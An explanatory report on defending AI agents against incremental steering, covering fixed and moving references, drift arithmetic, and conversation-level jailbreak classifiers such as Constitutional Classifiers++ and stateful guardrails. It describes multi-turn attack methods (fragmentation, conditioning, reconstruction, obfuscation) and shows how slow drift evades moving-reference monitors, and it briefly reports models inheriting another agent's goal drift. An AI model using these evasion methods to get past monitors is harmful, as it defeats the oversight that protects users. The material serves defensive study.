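# Defenses against incremental steering: fixed references, cumulative tracking and re-derivation

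## How small accepted changes add up to a large one

Incremental steering brings about a large change through a series of small proposals, each acceptable when compared with the state just before it. This report considers it in AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some authority of their own, such as spending money, editing files or granting access to other software. An agent that would refuse a large change outright may still arrive at it in stages. Somebody may plan the series, or several people may each ask for a little more without any plan. Defenses give the agent, or whoever supervises it, something other than the latest state to judge a proposal by.

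### Terms and a running example

A *proposal* is a request to change the plan, policy, permissions or direction of conversation that an agent works from. The *accepted state* is what the agent works from after the last accepted proposal. *Stepwise comparison* means judging a proposal only by how far it departs from the accepted state. A *fixed reference* is a stored starting point, such as the original instruction or grant of authority, that accepted proposals do not change. A *reference update* is a deliberate replacement of the fixed reference by people with the authority to make it.

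For example, an agent may spend $1,000 without asking for approval, and it accepts any proposal that raises this limit by at most 10%. The first proposal takes the limit to $1,100, the next to $1,210, and after 25 acceptances the limit is $1,000 × 1.1²⁵, or about $10,800. If somebody had asked for $10,800 at the outset, the agent would have refused, because that is a rise of more than 980%. Yet every increase it accepted was within its rule. The 25th increase alone adds about $985, nearly as much as the original limit.

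Tightening the rule slows the increase but doesn't stop it. With a cap of 1% per proposal, the limit passes $10,800 after 240 accepted proposals, and software can easily submit that many.

Two quantities describe how far the accepted state has moved. *Net drift* is the distance between the fixed reference and the current accepted state. *Path length* is the sum of the sizes of all accepted changes, including those later reversed. If x₀ is the fixed reference, xₙ the state after n acceptances, and d the distance between two states, then:

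- net drift = d(x₀, xₙ)
- path length = d(x₀, x₁) + d(x₁, x₂) + … + d(xₙ₋₁, xₙ)

In the spending example both come to about $9,800, since every change goes in the same direction. If the agent instead raised the limit to $1,100 and then cut it back to $1,000, net drift would be zero and path length $200. Net drift can never exceed path length. A cap of s on the size of each step therefore guarantees only that net drift after n acceptances is at most n × s, and that figure keeps growing for as long as proposals keep coming. (A percentage cap is looser still, because the steps compound.)

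### Two kinds of inertia

Some forms of reluctance to change help protect an agent from steering, but others leave it vulnerable. Research on human decisions contains examples of both.

Economists call the human tendency *status quo bias*. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave 486 students a questionnaire of hypothetical decisions. Some students saw the options presented equally, while others saw one option described as the current arrangement. From the pooled answers, they estimated that if two options are equally popular when presented equally, 59% of people will choose the one described as the status quo. With four equally popular options, the status quo's share rises from 25% to 38.5%. The students weren't paid for their answers, which is a reason for caution, but *Revisiting status quo bias*, a preregistered replication with two samples of just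 over 300 people each, found strong support for the effect in three of the four scenarios it repeated.

One form of inertia is a *change premium*, where the decision maker demands a clear gain before making any change. Samuelson and Zeckhauser measured this by asking students to imagine running a consulting firm that might move offices. Students whose firm was in the newer, better-placed building wanted an average rent cut of 22.4% to move to the older one. Students starting in the older building would pay the equivalent of only 10.1% extra to move to the newer one. Without bias, the two figures should be nearly equal.

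A change premium makes steering harder, especially in small steps. For example, a spending agent might require at least $200 of expected benefit before it changes the limit. A single increase worth $2,000 in benefit would pass this test. If the same increase were split into 25 equal parts, each would bring only $80, so the agent would reject them all. The protection depends on how accurately the agent estimates the benefit, and it also blocks small improvements that are sensible.

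The other form of inertia is a *step limit*, where the decision maker refuses large changes but accepts small ones. The spending example uses this rule. It makes steering possible because each accepted change moves the status quo, and the next small change starts from there.

Harvard University's health plans, which Samuelson and Zeckhauser also studied, come close to a natural example. Long-standing employees were much more likely than new ones to have the traditional Blue Cross/Blue Shield plan. Among those aged 42 to 51, 43.1% of people enrolled before 1980 had it, compared with 22.7% of recent enrollees, who more often chose a health maintenance organization (a prepaid plan with its own network of doctors). In 1985 a cheaper version of the Blue Cross plan with higher deductibles became available. About 5% of all enrollees (466 people) switched to it from the standard plan, whereas fewer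 than 4% made a switch of any kind in the two following years. Old and new employees took up the cheaper version at virtually the same rate. Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe the switch as a marginal change that was easier to make than a comparison of several unfamiliar plans. The cheaper version was also a good deal for people who wanted to keep their doctors, so the episode doesn't show that people switched because the change was small.

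One of their explanations for the bias is that analysis takes effort, so people may do it once and afterwards presume that the existing arrangement had good reasons behind it. In the spending example, an agent that reasons this way at the 25th proposal will assume that somebody once justified the $9,850 limit, when in fact nobody did and each step was accepted because it was small.

But human anchoring is weaker than this. In another task on the questionnaire, students divided scarce water between a town and its farmers after reading what the previous commissioner had allotted to the town. When that figure was 100,000, 200,000 or 300,000 acre-feet, the students' average allotments were 153,000, 183,000 and 200,000. The status quo influenced them, but the needs of the town and the farms kept their allotments closer to the middle. If each average became the next commissioner's starting point,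 the allotment would settle at around 176,000 acre-feet (interpolating between the three results) wherever it began, whereas an agent that relies on stepwise comparison alone has nothing to bring it back towards a particular value.

Evidence on status quo bias in language models is mixed. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested configurations that included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 32 everyday two-option decisions. The models estimated the probability that one option was better for the person in the story. Some prompts labeled an option the status quo or a prefilled default, and made clear that chance had assigned the label and that switching was free. The preregistered tests confirmed no effect of either label. Advice from an informed adviser, included as a check, moved the estimates by more than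 five percentage points in every configuration.

As Jhang points out, failing to confirm an effect does not show that there is none, and the experiment measured judgments about a third party, not the models' own choices. Jhang also notes that earlier findings conflict. The models that Malberg and colleagues tested in 2025 preferred change on average, while Horton and colleagues found a preference for the status quo under their prompts. Jhang's study also did not test how a model behaves when the status quo moves, as it does in incremental steering. Every question went to the model in a separate call with no memory of the others, so no answer could become the starting point for the next.

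### Agenda control

Since the 1970s, political scientists have studied the related problem of how much power a person gains by choosing which proposals a committee votes on, and in what order. They call this power *agenda control*, and an example with three voters is enough to show it.

Suppose the voters rank four plans, from best to worst, as follows:

- Voter 1: X, Y, W, Z
- Voter 2: Y, W, Z, X
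- Voter 3: Z, X, Y, W

Plan Y is in force. The chair puts one alternative at a time against the current plan, and the majority decides.

| Vote | Voters in favor of the change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 1 and 3 | X replaces Y |
| Z against X | 2 and 3 | Z replaces X |
| W against Z | 1 and 2 | W replaces Z |
| W directly against Y | none | Y would have stayed |

After three votes, each won by an honest majority, the committee has adopted W. All three voters rank W below the plan they started with, so a direct vote between the two would have rejected W unanimously. The chair can do this because the majority prefers X to Y, Z to X, and Y to Z. This *majority cycle* can arise even though every voter has a consistent ranking.

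McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed how far such cycles can extend. In his model, policies are points in a space of two or more dimensions, such as the tax rate and the defense budget. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers policies closer to it, and majority rule decides between pairs. If every policy can be beaten by some alternative, then all the points in the space belong to a single cycle. A chair can then get from any policy to any other through a series of majority votes, provided that the voters vote sincerely each time and do not look ahead. The explainer *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting* stresses that the result does not apply where there is a stable policy, meaning one that no alternative can beat. With only one dimension and preferences of this type, the median voter's ideal point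 is always stable.

In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) later dropped the requirement that voters judge policies by distance, assuming only that their preferences are continuous and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. McKelvey concluded that under these weaker assumptions an agenda can generally reach virtually any point, including points that every voter likes less than some alternative.

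These theorems establish that a path exists, but not that a chair could find it or get a committee to sit through it. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, argue that plausible agendas will probably end up near the center of the policy space, because it is much easier to move a committee towards the center than away from it.

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, model a vote in which one party makes a proposal and the voters can only accept it or keep a fallback. The worse the fallback is for the voters, the more the proposer can extract. Suppose a voter's ideal spending limit is $3,000 and the voter dislikes errors in either direction equally. If the fallback is $1,000, the voter will accept a limit as high as $5,000, because that is no further from the ideal than the fallback is. If the fallback is zero,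 the voter will accept a limit as high as $6,000.

The model becomes more relevant to steering when proposals repeat and each accepted proposal becomes the next fallback. *Running against the status quo* (Ingberman, 1985) extended the analysis of controlled agendas to a series of referendums of this general type, with voters who do not look ahead. In the example, once the limit reaches $5,000, the voter rejects every further increase, however small, because it would move the limit further from the voter's ideal of $3,000. The agent in the running example has no ideal limit, only a rule about the size of steps, so nothing stops it from accepting small increases past $5,000 or any other amount.

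### How far the comparison with an AI agent goes

An agent that uses stepwise comparison is in much the same position as the committee. Somebody else chooses the proposals and their order. The agent compares each proposal only with the current state, and whatever it accepts becomes the fallback for the next decision. In both cases, a series of individually defensible approvals leads to an outcome that a direct vote or a direct request would not have produced.

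McKelvey's results depend on a different mechanism, though, because they concern groups. A single agent with one stable and consistent ranking cannot go round in a circle if it accepts only changes that it ranks higher, since the final state must then rank above the first. Voting cycles also don't explain the spending example, which has one dimension and one decision maker. In that example, each new limit is close to the previous one, but the differences add up. A limit of $1,100 is within 10% of $1,000, and $1,210 is within 10% of $1,100, but $1,210 is 21% above $1,000.

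The voting results apply more literally to AI systems in two situations. Developers may have a committee of models or human reviewers decide by majority whether to approve a change. A single agent may also score proposals on several criteria and accept any that does better than the current plan on most of them. If cost, speed and security take the place of the three voters in the table, the same three steps lead this agent to a plan that is worse on every criterion than the one it began with.

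Defenses against incremental steering change what the agent or its supervisor examines. One defense compares each proposal with a fixed reference, for example by checking every new spending limit against the original $1,000 as well as the current limit. A conversation-level classifier labels an exchange or a whole conversation as safe or unsafe, taking earlier turns into account. A running score, updated at each turn, accumulates evidence when no single turn is suspicious enough to act on. A cumulative budget caps the total change, disclosure or authority that a series of proposals may obtain. In re-derivation, the agent sets aside the accepted state and works out the decision again from the original goals and checked facts. It asks what spending limit the task requires rather than whether the current limit of $9,850 may rise by another 10%.

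## Comparing each proposal with a fixed reference

The most direct of these defenses compares each proposal with a fixed reference. Whoever supervises the agent stores the reference x₀ and chooses a distance function d and a radius R. For each proposal, a program works out the state x that the agent would be in after accepting it and computes d(x₀, x). If the distance is at most R, the proposal goes on to any other checks. Otherwise, the agent refuses it or escalates it to a person with the authority to decide.

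The agent enters only states that have passed the check, so every accepted state lies within R of the reference, no matter how many proposals came before. By contrast, a tolerance of e per step allows net drift of up to n × e after n accepted proposals.

In the spending example, suppose the company caps the limit at 50% above the original, or $1,500. Four raises of 10% take the limit to $1,464. The fifth would take it to $1,611, so the agent refuses it. Smaller steps no longer help the proposer much. With raises of 1%, the agent accepts 40 and refuses the 41st, which would also exceed $1,500.

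The proposer can still collect almost the whole $500, so R should be an amount of change the company could accept, not the point at which it would start to worry. It also makes sense to keep the stepwise rule, because the fixed check alone would allow a jump from $1,000 to $1,500 in a single proposal.

### What to store as the reference

The opening request is the easiest reference to obtain, since every conversation has one. But the person steering the agent may have written it, and can then choose what the agent compares later proposals with. Opening requests also tend to be short, and one like "Help me plan a trip" is compatible with thousands of different plans.

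A written specification comes from the developer or operator, so the person making proposals doesn't control it. *Guardrailed Meta-Agent Loops* (2026) describes a system that treats the human-written policy as a separate part of its state. Operators may change settings such as the number of processors when they resume a run, but those settings never let the machine write to the policy. But somebody has to interpret a specification written in ordinary prose before they can say how far a proposal departs from it.

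A grant of permissions is a more precise reference. If the company lists what the agent may read, change and spend, software can find every difference between a proposed list and the original. But the list covers only what its author thought to include, and it usually leaves out what the permissions are for.

Whichever reference the company chooses, a separate program should make the comparison, because giving the agent a copy of its original goal is not enough. In a stock-trading simulation described in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent models kept to the goal of maximizing a fictional hedge fund's profits even under pressure to abandon it. But when their context contained the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often adopted the drift without correcting it.

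### How to measure the distance

For permissions, the natural distance is a set difference, the number of items that appear in one list but not the other. If an agent starts with permission to read invoices and draft payments, and a proposal would also let it send payments and add new payees, the distance is two. Removals should count as well, because a proposal might drop a duty to log each payment. A plain count gives permission to read a calendar the same weight as permission to send money, so the company needs to weight dangerous permissions more heavily or escalate every request for one.

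For text, developers often use an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a model computes so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The usual distance between two embeddings is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. This distance is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite.

Cosine distance makes stepwise comparison even weaker than the n × e bound suggests. The bound relies on the triangle inequality, the rule that going directly from one point to another is never longer than going through a third, and cosine distance doesn't satisfy it. For example, a 5° turn is a distance of about 0.004. Ten such turns add up to about 0.04, but if they all go in the same direction, the distance from the start is about 0.36. The fixed check avoids this problem because it measures the distance from the start directly.

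A third option is to have a model judge each proposal or reply against a written rubric. In *Drift No More?* (2025), Dongre, Rossi and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 the original goal, the user profile and the conversation so far, and asked it to rate each reply from 1 (not aligned) to 5 (perfectly aligned). A judge can consider whether a change serves the original purpose, which set differences and embeddings can't do.

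But a judge makes mistakes, and a proposer may be able to try again. If a judge passes 2% of proposals outside the radius, and its errors are independent, someone who submits 100 such proposals has an 87% chance of getting at least one through. The fixed-reference guarantee limits the judge's score, and it limits the actual change only as far as that score is accurate.

Dongre and colleagues also used a statistical distance, comparing the probabilities a tested model gave each next word with those from GPT-4.1, which had the original goal in its prompt. The tested models played customers of a shop or an airline. Their divergence from GPT-4.1 leveled off over the conversation instead of growing, and restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 generally reduced it. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the estimated level fell from 20.4 to 17.6.

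This is encouraging about models that lose track of a goal by themselves, but it is weaker evidence about deliberate steering. In a separate task, users made requests that conflicted more and more with the original instructions. Divergence again stayed within bounds, but the task lasted only eight turns. GPT-4.1 also read the growing conversation before each comparison, so the standard itself could shift along with the accepted state.

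### Why a reference that follows the state fails

Many monitoring systems update their reference on purpose so that they can adapt to legitimate change. Suppose that after each acceptance, the reference moves towards the accepted state and closes a fraction a of the gap between them. Let v be the size of each step, always in the same direction, and let g be the gap that the program measures when it checks a proposal. After the agent accepts, the gap shrinks to (1 − a) × g. The next proposal adds v, so:

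- next gap = (1 − a) × g + v
- gap at the nth proposal = (v/a) × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ)

The gap rises towards v/a but never exceeds it. If v/a is at most R, the alarm never sounds, even though the state moves by v at every step.

To apply this to percentage raises, we can measure distance in logarithms, so that equal percentages become equal steps. A 4% raise is a step of ln 1.04, or 0.039. With a = 0.1, the gap can reach at most 0.392. An alarm set at 50% above the reference requires a gap of ln 1.5, or 0.405, so it never sounds. After 60 raises, the limit is about 10.5 times the original.

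The table compares this moving reference with a fixed one, using the same alarm level and a starting limit of $1,000.

| Size of each raise | Fixed reference | Moving reference (a = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Stops the 5th raise, at a limit of $1,464 | Stops the 6th raise, at $1,611 |
| 5% | Stops the 9th raise, at $1,477 | Stops the 17th raise, at $2,183 |
| 4% | Stops the 11th raise, at $1,480 | Never stops; the limit is $10,520 after 60 raises |

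The moving reference does almost as well as the fixed one against large steps. It fails against small ones because it restricts how fast the limit rises but not how far. Here, any steady raise below about 4.1% can continue forever.

*HoloAegis* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a system for filtering the inputs of language models, uses a moving reference. It turns the conversation into embeddings and keeps two running averages of them, a fast one that gives more weight to recent turns and a slow one that gives more weight to older turns. The system raises an alarm when the cosine distance between the two averages passes a threshold.

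Both averages follow the conversation, so the derivation above applies to each of them. If the conversation drifts steadily in a roughly straight line, each average trails it by a constant amount. The gap between the averages settles at v × (1/a_slow − 1/a_fast), where v is the drift per turn and a is the fraction of its distance to the conversation that each average closes per turn. With fractions of 0.1 and 0.5, the gap settles at eight times the drift per turn. A sudden change of subject would temporarily produce a large gap, but the gap from a slow enough drift would never reach the threshold.

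Li and colleagues tested the idea on 496 conversations and reported AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The difference between the two averages scored 0.730, compared with 0.684 for a single running average and 0.656 for the last turn alone. The confidence intervals overlap, and Li and colleagues call the result a promising signal rather than a decisive advantage. They don't report separate results for fast and slow drift.

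*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyzes the same weakness in computer security systems that accept a piece of network traffic if it lies within a set radius of the average of earlier traffic, and then update the average. One of the update rules it covers is the rule above, with a equal to one divided by the number of stored points. An attacker who keeps sending traffic from the edge of the accepted region can drag the average towards a target that the system would have rejected at first.

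The effort an attacker needs to move the average depends on how many past points the system keeps. It grows in proportion to the distance if the system keeps a fixed number of points, but Nelson and Joseph showed in 2006 that it grows exponentially if the system keeps them all. For a system that starts with 100 points, moving the average by five times the radius takes 500 accepted points in the first case and nearly 15,000 in the second. However, keeping every point also makes the system slow to adapt to honest changes.

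Kloft and Laskov also proved that an attacker's progress has an upper limit under certain constraints, such as when the attacker controls only a small enough share of the traffic. The remaining traffic then pulls the average back. An agent may not have this protection, since every proposal it receives can come from one person.

A similar problem arises when the reference stays fixed but the radius grows. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, point out that if an attacker can get a system to relax its threshold, the system appears further from danger even though the agent's behavior hasn't improved. An agent at a distance of 0.4 has used 80% of a threshold of 0.5, but only 40% if the threshold doubles. They propose that automatic adjustments should only tighten a threshold, and that only a human operator should loosen it. The drawback is that a threshold that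 has become too tight stays that way until somebody steps in. Their argument is theoretical, and they leave measurement to later work.

A defense can also pull the agent back towards the reference instead of letting the reference follow the agent. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) models an agent whose behavior drifts at a rate α while a fixed contract corrects it at a rate γ, in proportion to how far it has strayed. The average distance from the contract settles at α/γ. This has the same form as the v/a gap for a moving reference, but it is the distance from a point that doesn't move, so the agent stays near where it began. The result depends on the model's assumption that the correction gets stronger as the agent strays further.

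### Tests on conversations

The direction of a conversation is harder to measure than a spending limit. The most detailed evidence on how well a fixed reference works for conversations comes from *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026), which studies conversations that become harmful even though each turn looks acceptable. The paper calls this Conversational Risk Accumulation.

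One of their signals is the distance from an anchor, which is an embedding e₀ of what the user said they wanted at the start. At turn t, the system embeds a summary of the conversation as eₜ and computes:

- anchor distance = 1 − cos(e₀, eₜ)

Their full framework also measures how much sensitive information the assistant has disclosed, which a later section covers, and whether its refusals are becoming less frequent.

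To test these signals, Mishra and colleagues generated 1,200 conversations from templates. Half were harmful, and each kind of harmful conversation had harmless counterparts on similar topics. Every conversation had eight user turns, so that a detector couldn't succeed just by counting turns. The harmful ones belonged to three families:

- In *fragmentation*, the user splits a prohibited request into parts that look harmless.
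- In *conditioning*, the user gradually wears down the assistant's refusals.
- In *aggregation*, the user collects facts about a person that are harmless separately but sensitive together.

On the 240 conversations held out for testing, anchor distance alone scored an AUROC of 0.553, barely better than chance. A weighted sum of all three signals scored only 0.598. CRA-Net, a small neural network that reads the signals in sequence, scored 0.993, and GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model, scored 1.000 as a judge of the full transcript. With thresholds meant to catch 90% of harmful conversations, anchor distance also flagged 66.7% of the harmless ones, compared with 0.8% for CRA-Net and none for the judge.

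Anchor distance performed very differently across the three families, which its overall score doesn't show. It scored 0.992 on fragmentation and a perfect 1.000 on conditioning, but 0.000 on aggregation, meaning that every harmless aggregation conversation moved further from its starting point than every harmful one did. Mishra and colleagues attribute the failures on aggregation to the many recognizable names in the harmless conversations, which were about figures such as Marie Curie. That explains why their disclosure measure failed, but anchor distance doesn't count names. More likely, somebody building a profile of one person keeps asking about the same subject and so stays close to the anchor. Reversing the signal wouldn't help, because it would then fail on the other two families.

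A detector trained on template-generated data may have learned the templates' wording, so Mishra and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase the templates and ran the tests again. They also ran a test on 750 multi-turn attacks from an existing collection, which they describe as human-written, and 222 harmless conversations that people had shared from real use. All of these had three user turns. The table gives the AUROC for each test. "Adjusted CRA-Net" is a version trained so that its internal representation doesn't reveal which family a conversation came from.

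| Detector | Original templates | Paraphrased templates | Human-written attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor distance | 0.553 | 0.616 | 0.616 |
| CRA-Net | 0.993 | 0.829 | 0.919 |
| Adjusted CRA-Net | 0.919 | 0.919 | 0.929 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 1.000 | 1.000 | Not reported |

CRA-Net's fall from 0.993 to 0.829 suggests that it had relied partly on wording. It also performed poorly on some unfamiliar kinds of attack. When it was trained on the original templates for two families and tested on the third, it scored 1.000 with conditioning held out, 0.447 with fragmentation held out and 0.000 with aggregation held out.

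The results on human-written conversations also call for some caution, because the harmful and harmless conversations came from different collections and a detector may have picked up differences in style as well as in harm. A detector that ranks conversations well can also still miss many attacks at a given threshold. At the threshold Mishra and colleagues had set on the synthetic data, CRA-Net caught only 20.7% of the human-written attacks, while flagging 1.8% of the harmless conversations.

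Among existing safety classifiers, Qwen3Guard scored 0.997 on the same attacks. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.695, though it scored 0.996 on the paraphrased data.

The study added two more attack families to test what happens when an attacker avoids drifting. In one, the conversation stays within an established role. In the other, harmless material surrounds the harmful request. Anchor distance scored 0.653 and 0.792, respectively. CRA-Net scored higher, at 0.864 and 0.974, but it had trained on examples of both. The study also describes three ways of altering harmful conversations to evade detection but reports no results for them. Its best evidence on evasion therefore comes from the two added families, which show that an attacker can weaken the anchor signal considerably by staying on topic.

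The main argument for the weaker signals is that they take little time and money to compute. Computing all three took 73 milliseconds per turn on an ordinary processor for an eight-turn conversation, but 1.7 seconds at 128 turns because the test program recomputed them over the whole conversation at every turn. The judge took one to three seconds and cost about $0.0003 per conversation. It also required sending the transcript to another company, and in this setup it scored only the whole conversation, so it gave no warning along the way.

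For assistants that look up documents, Mishra and colleagues suggest replacing the anchor with the average of the material retrieved over the last few turns. This may help detect answers that go beyond the documents, but it brings back a moving reference. The retrieved material depends on the user's questions, so a user who slowly changes the subject also shifts the reference.

The guarantee still holds for a spending limit or a list of permissions, where the program can measure exactly what the company cares about. The tests show how much protection is lost when the distance only approximates what the company cares about. An agent that used anchor distance would stay within R of the opening request, but the conversation could still be harmful.

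### How a fixed reference can fail

A proposal can stay within the allowed distance from the reference and still cause harm. A cap of 50% may be reasonable for each of several quantities but too generous for all of them together. If an agent's limit per payment, its number of payments per day and its number of accounts each rise by 50%, the total it can spend in a day becomes nearly 3.4 times the original, even though each increase passes its own check. The company can avoid this by also capping the product, which here is the most the agent could spend in a day.

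In other cases the harm comes from what the agent does with authority it already has. Marín and Chaudhary give the example of a $4,800 bank transfer. One is normal, but five in a row to the same destination may be an attempt to move a large sum without triggering a reporting requirement. Since the transfers don't change the agent's limit or permissions, its distance from the reference stays at zero. Catching them requires a record of the total, which a cumulative budget provides.

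The state can also change along a dimension that nobody measures. Suppose the company checks that the agent's limit is still $1,000, but a series of proposals shortens the period from a day to twelve hours and eventually to one hour. The agent can now spend $24,000 a day, and the check still passes. The conversations that stay within an established role are similar, because the subject remains the same while the assistant becomes willing to do more. Adding dimensions to the check helps, but somebody has to think of them in advance. For permissions, listing what the agent may do and escalating everything else is safer than listing dangerous changes.

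Finally, the reference may be too vague to measure from. If the original instruction was to "keep travel costs reasonable," a judge could accept a limit of $1,500 or $5,000. It may well use the current limit as a guide, and then a slightly higher one will seem reasonable every time. The agent would be back to stepwise comparison even though the original instruction never changed. To prevent this, the company can turn the instruction into a number or a list before the agent receives its first proposal, when there is no accepted state to influence the choice.

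## Classifying the whole conversation

A conversation-level classifier is meant to detect harm directly from the conversation's text. An embedding distance measures only how far the conversation has moved, not whether it has become harmful.

### What the classifier reads and when it runs

Simpler safety filters check one piece of text at a time, either the user's latest message (input filters) or the model's latest reply (output filters). In incremental steering, each message and reply can look acceptable by itself, so both kinds of filter may pass the whole series.

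A conversation-level classifier can run before, during or after a reply. Before the reply, it reads everything up to the user's latest message, and the system can refuse to answer. During the reply, it reassesses the text as the model writes, and the system can cut the reply off. After the reply, it has the most evidence, but it can prevent harm only if the system withholds the reply until the check is complete.

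The output is usually a probability, which the system compares with a threshold τ:

- risk at turn t = Pr(harmful | conversation up to turn t)
- the alarm sounds at the first turn where the risk reaches τ

A lower threshold catches more harmful conversations but raises the false-positive rate, the share of harmless conversations that the classifier flags. Some classifiers also output the type of harm or a recommended action.

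Unlike a cap on a spending limit, a classifier offers no guarantee, only an error rate measured on whatever conversations its developers tested.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has built classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It trains them on synthetic data generated from a "constitution", written rules about what the model may and may not help with. The system it described in 2025 used separate input and output classifiers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this system reduced the success rate of *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4% and added 23.7% to computing costs.

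Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report two kinds of attack that got past this design. In a reconstruction attack, the user spreads a harmful request over pieces that look harmless, and the model puts them together. In an obfuscation attack, the model replies in innocent-sounding terms whose meaning depends on the prompt. Both take advantage of the fact that neither classifier reads the prompt and the reply together. (The attacks also make the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another.)

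The researchers addressed this with an *exchange classifier*. It first assesses the user's prompt. Then, as the model writes its reply, it assesses each new batch of tokens (words or parts of words) in the context of the conversation so far. A phrase that seems harmless in the reply may look different next to the prompt that gave it a second meaning. The exchange classifier needed no special training because the existing input classifier worked well in this role. But it took about 50% more compute to run than the older design, since a larger model had to process the replies.

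To reduce compute, Cunningham and colleagues use two classifiers in a *cascade*. A small classifier checks every exchange and sends anything suspicious to one about three times its size. The small classifier's threshold can be low because a flag leads only to a second check, not a refusal. About 10% of traffic reaches the larger classifier. If the larger one uses one unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses about 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43 units. The drawback is that the better classifier never checks an attack that the small one misses.

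Their final design replaces the small classifier with a *linear probe*. While a language model writes, it computes large sets of internal numbers, or activations, for each token. The probe reuses them:

- risk at token t = σ(w · aₜ + b)

Here aₜ is the list of activations from all the model's layers, w and b are values learned in training, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, in one example, it needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

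Harmful and harmless exchanges often open in the same way, which matters for incremental steering and also makes it harder to train a probe to monitor a conversation as it develops. Each training label covers a whole exchange, so ordinary training would push the probe towards a risk score of 0.5 throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm, so a low score on a harmless opening adds almost nothing to the training loss. They also keep a single odd token from dominating by averaging scores over 16 tokens in training and using a weighted average of recent scores in deployment.

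In the complete system, the probe monitors every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. Combining them helps because they tend to make different mistakes. On a set of red-team exchanges, the scores of the probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than the scores of two separate classifiers.

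Cunningham and colleagues tested each system by having people try to find a single strategy that would work on eight questions about weapons. They counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of the questions, it got an answer that scored at least half as high for harmful detail as an unprotected model's answer.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Production traffic flagged |
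|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe with classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier's vulnerability rate is less than half that of the older design, but it is based on only two vulnerabilities, too few to show with much confidence that the exchange classifier is harder to break. If the two systems were equally hard to break, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about 25% of the time by chance. The 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 0.001 to 0.032 per 1,000 queries, which includes the older design's rate.

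Pooling the three newer systems gives somewhat stronger evidence. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and a result at least this favorable would occur by chance about 4.5% of the time. This calculation treats queries as independent, but one person may send thousands of variations on the same idea.

The two systems also guarded different models, Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier and Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the older design. Cunningham and colleagues don't think this affects the comparison much, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. A bigger concern is that the exchange classifier used a larger model to read replies than the older design did, so some of the improvement may come from the larger model and not from reading the prompt and reply together.

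Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a strategy that got it to answer all eight questions at half the detail of an unprotected model. Nobody in the bounty program found one for the cascade either, but experts working outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. Whether a universal jailbreak is found therefore depends partly on who is looking and for how long.

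The reduction in computing is much clearer than the gains in robustness. The final system uses about one-fortieth as much computing as the first exchange classifier, and Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

The flag rate of 0.05%, or one query in 2,000, comes from a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. It includes any flagged queries that really were harmful, so it isn't exactly a false-positive rate. Anthropic presents it as an 87% drop from the 2025 system's 0.38%. But the table's updated version of the older design flagged only 0.073%, which suggests that most of the drop came from changes other than reading the whole exchange.

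These tests are relevant to incremental steering because a reconstruction attack also consists of parts that look acceptable separately. However, the participants were seeking answers about weapons, not trying to change an agent's plan or permissions. A classifier that has learned rules about weapons isn't trained to flag a 10% rise in a spending limit. The spending agent's developer would have to write rules about authority and train a classifier on examples of authority gradually expanding.

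### Reading a long conversation in parts

The obvious way to classify a conversation is to join all the turns and give the text to one model. The computation grows quickly with length because a standard transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, compares every token with every other token. A conversation with 24 turns of 256 tokens has 6,144 tokens, so each layer makes about 37.7 million comparisons. If the model reads each turn separately, each layer makes 24 × 256², or about 1.6 million.

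But separate readings can't detect a pattern across turns, so a second model has to combine them. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, describe a *hierarchical* classifier that works as follows:

1. A language model reads each turn and produces a summary of it, in the form of a list of numbers, along with a similar list for every token.
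2. A smaller model compares the summaries with one another, using labels for the speaker and the position of each turn.
3. The smaller model also looks back at the individual tokens, in case a summary has lost an important phrase.
4. It combines the results into one probability that the conversation is a jailbreak.

Hu and colleagues, who work at the security company Zscaler, tested the classifier on 14,038 conversations.

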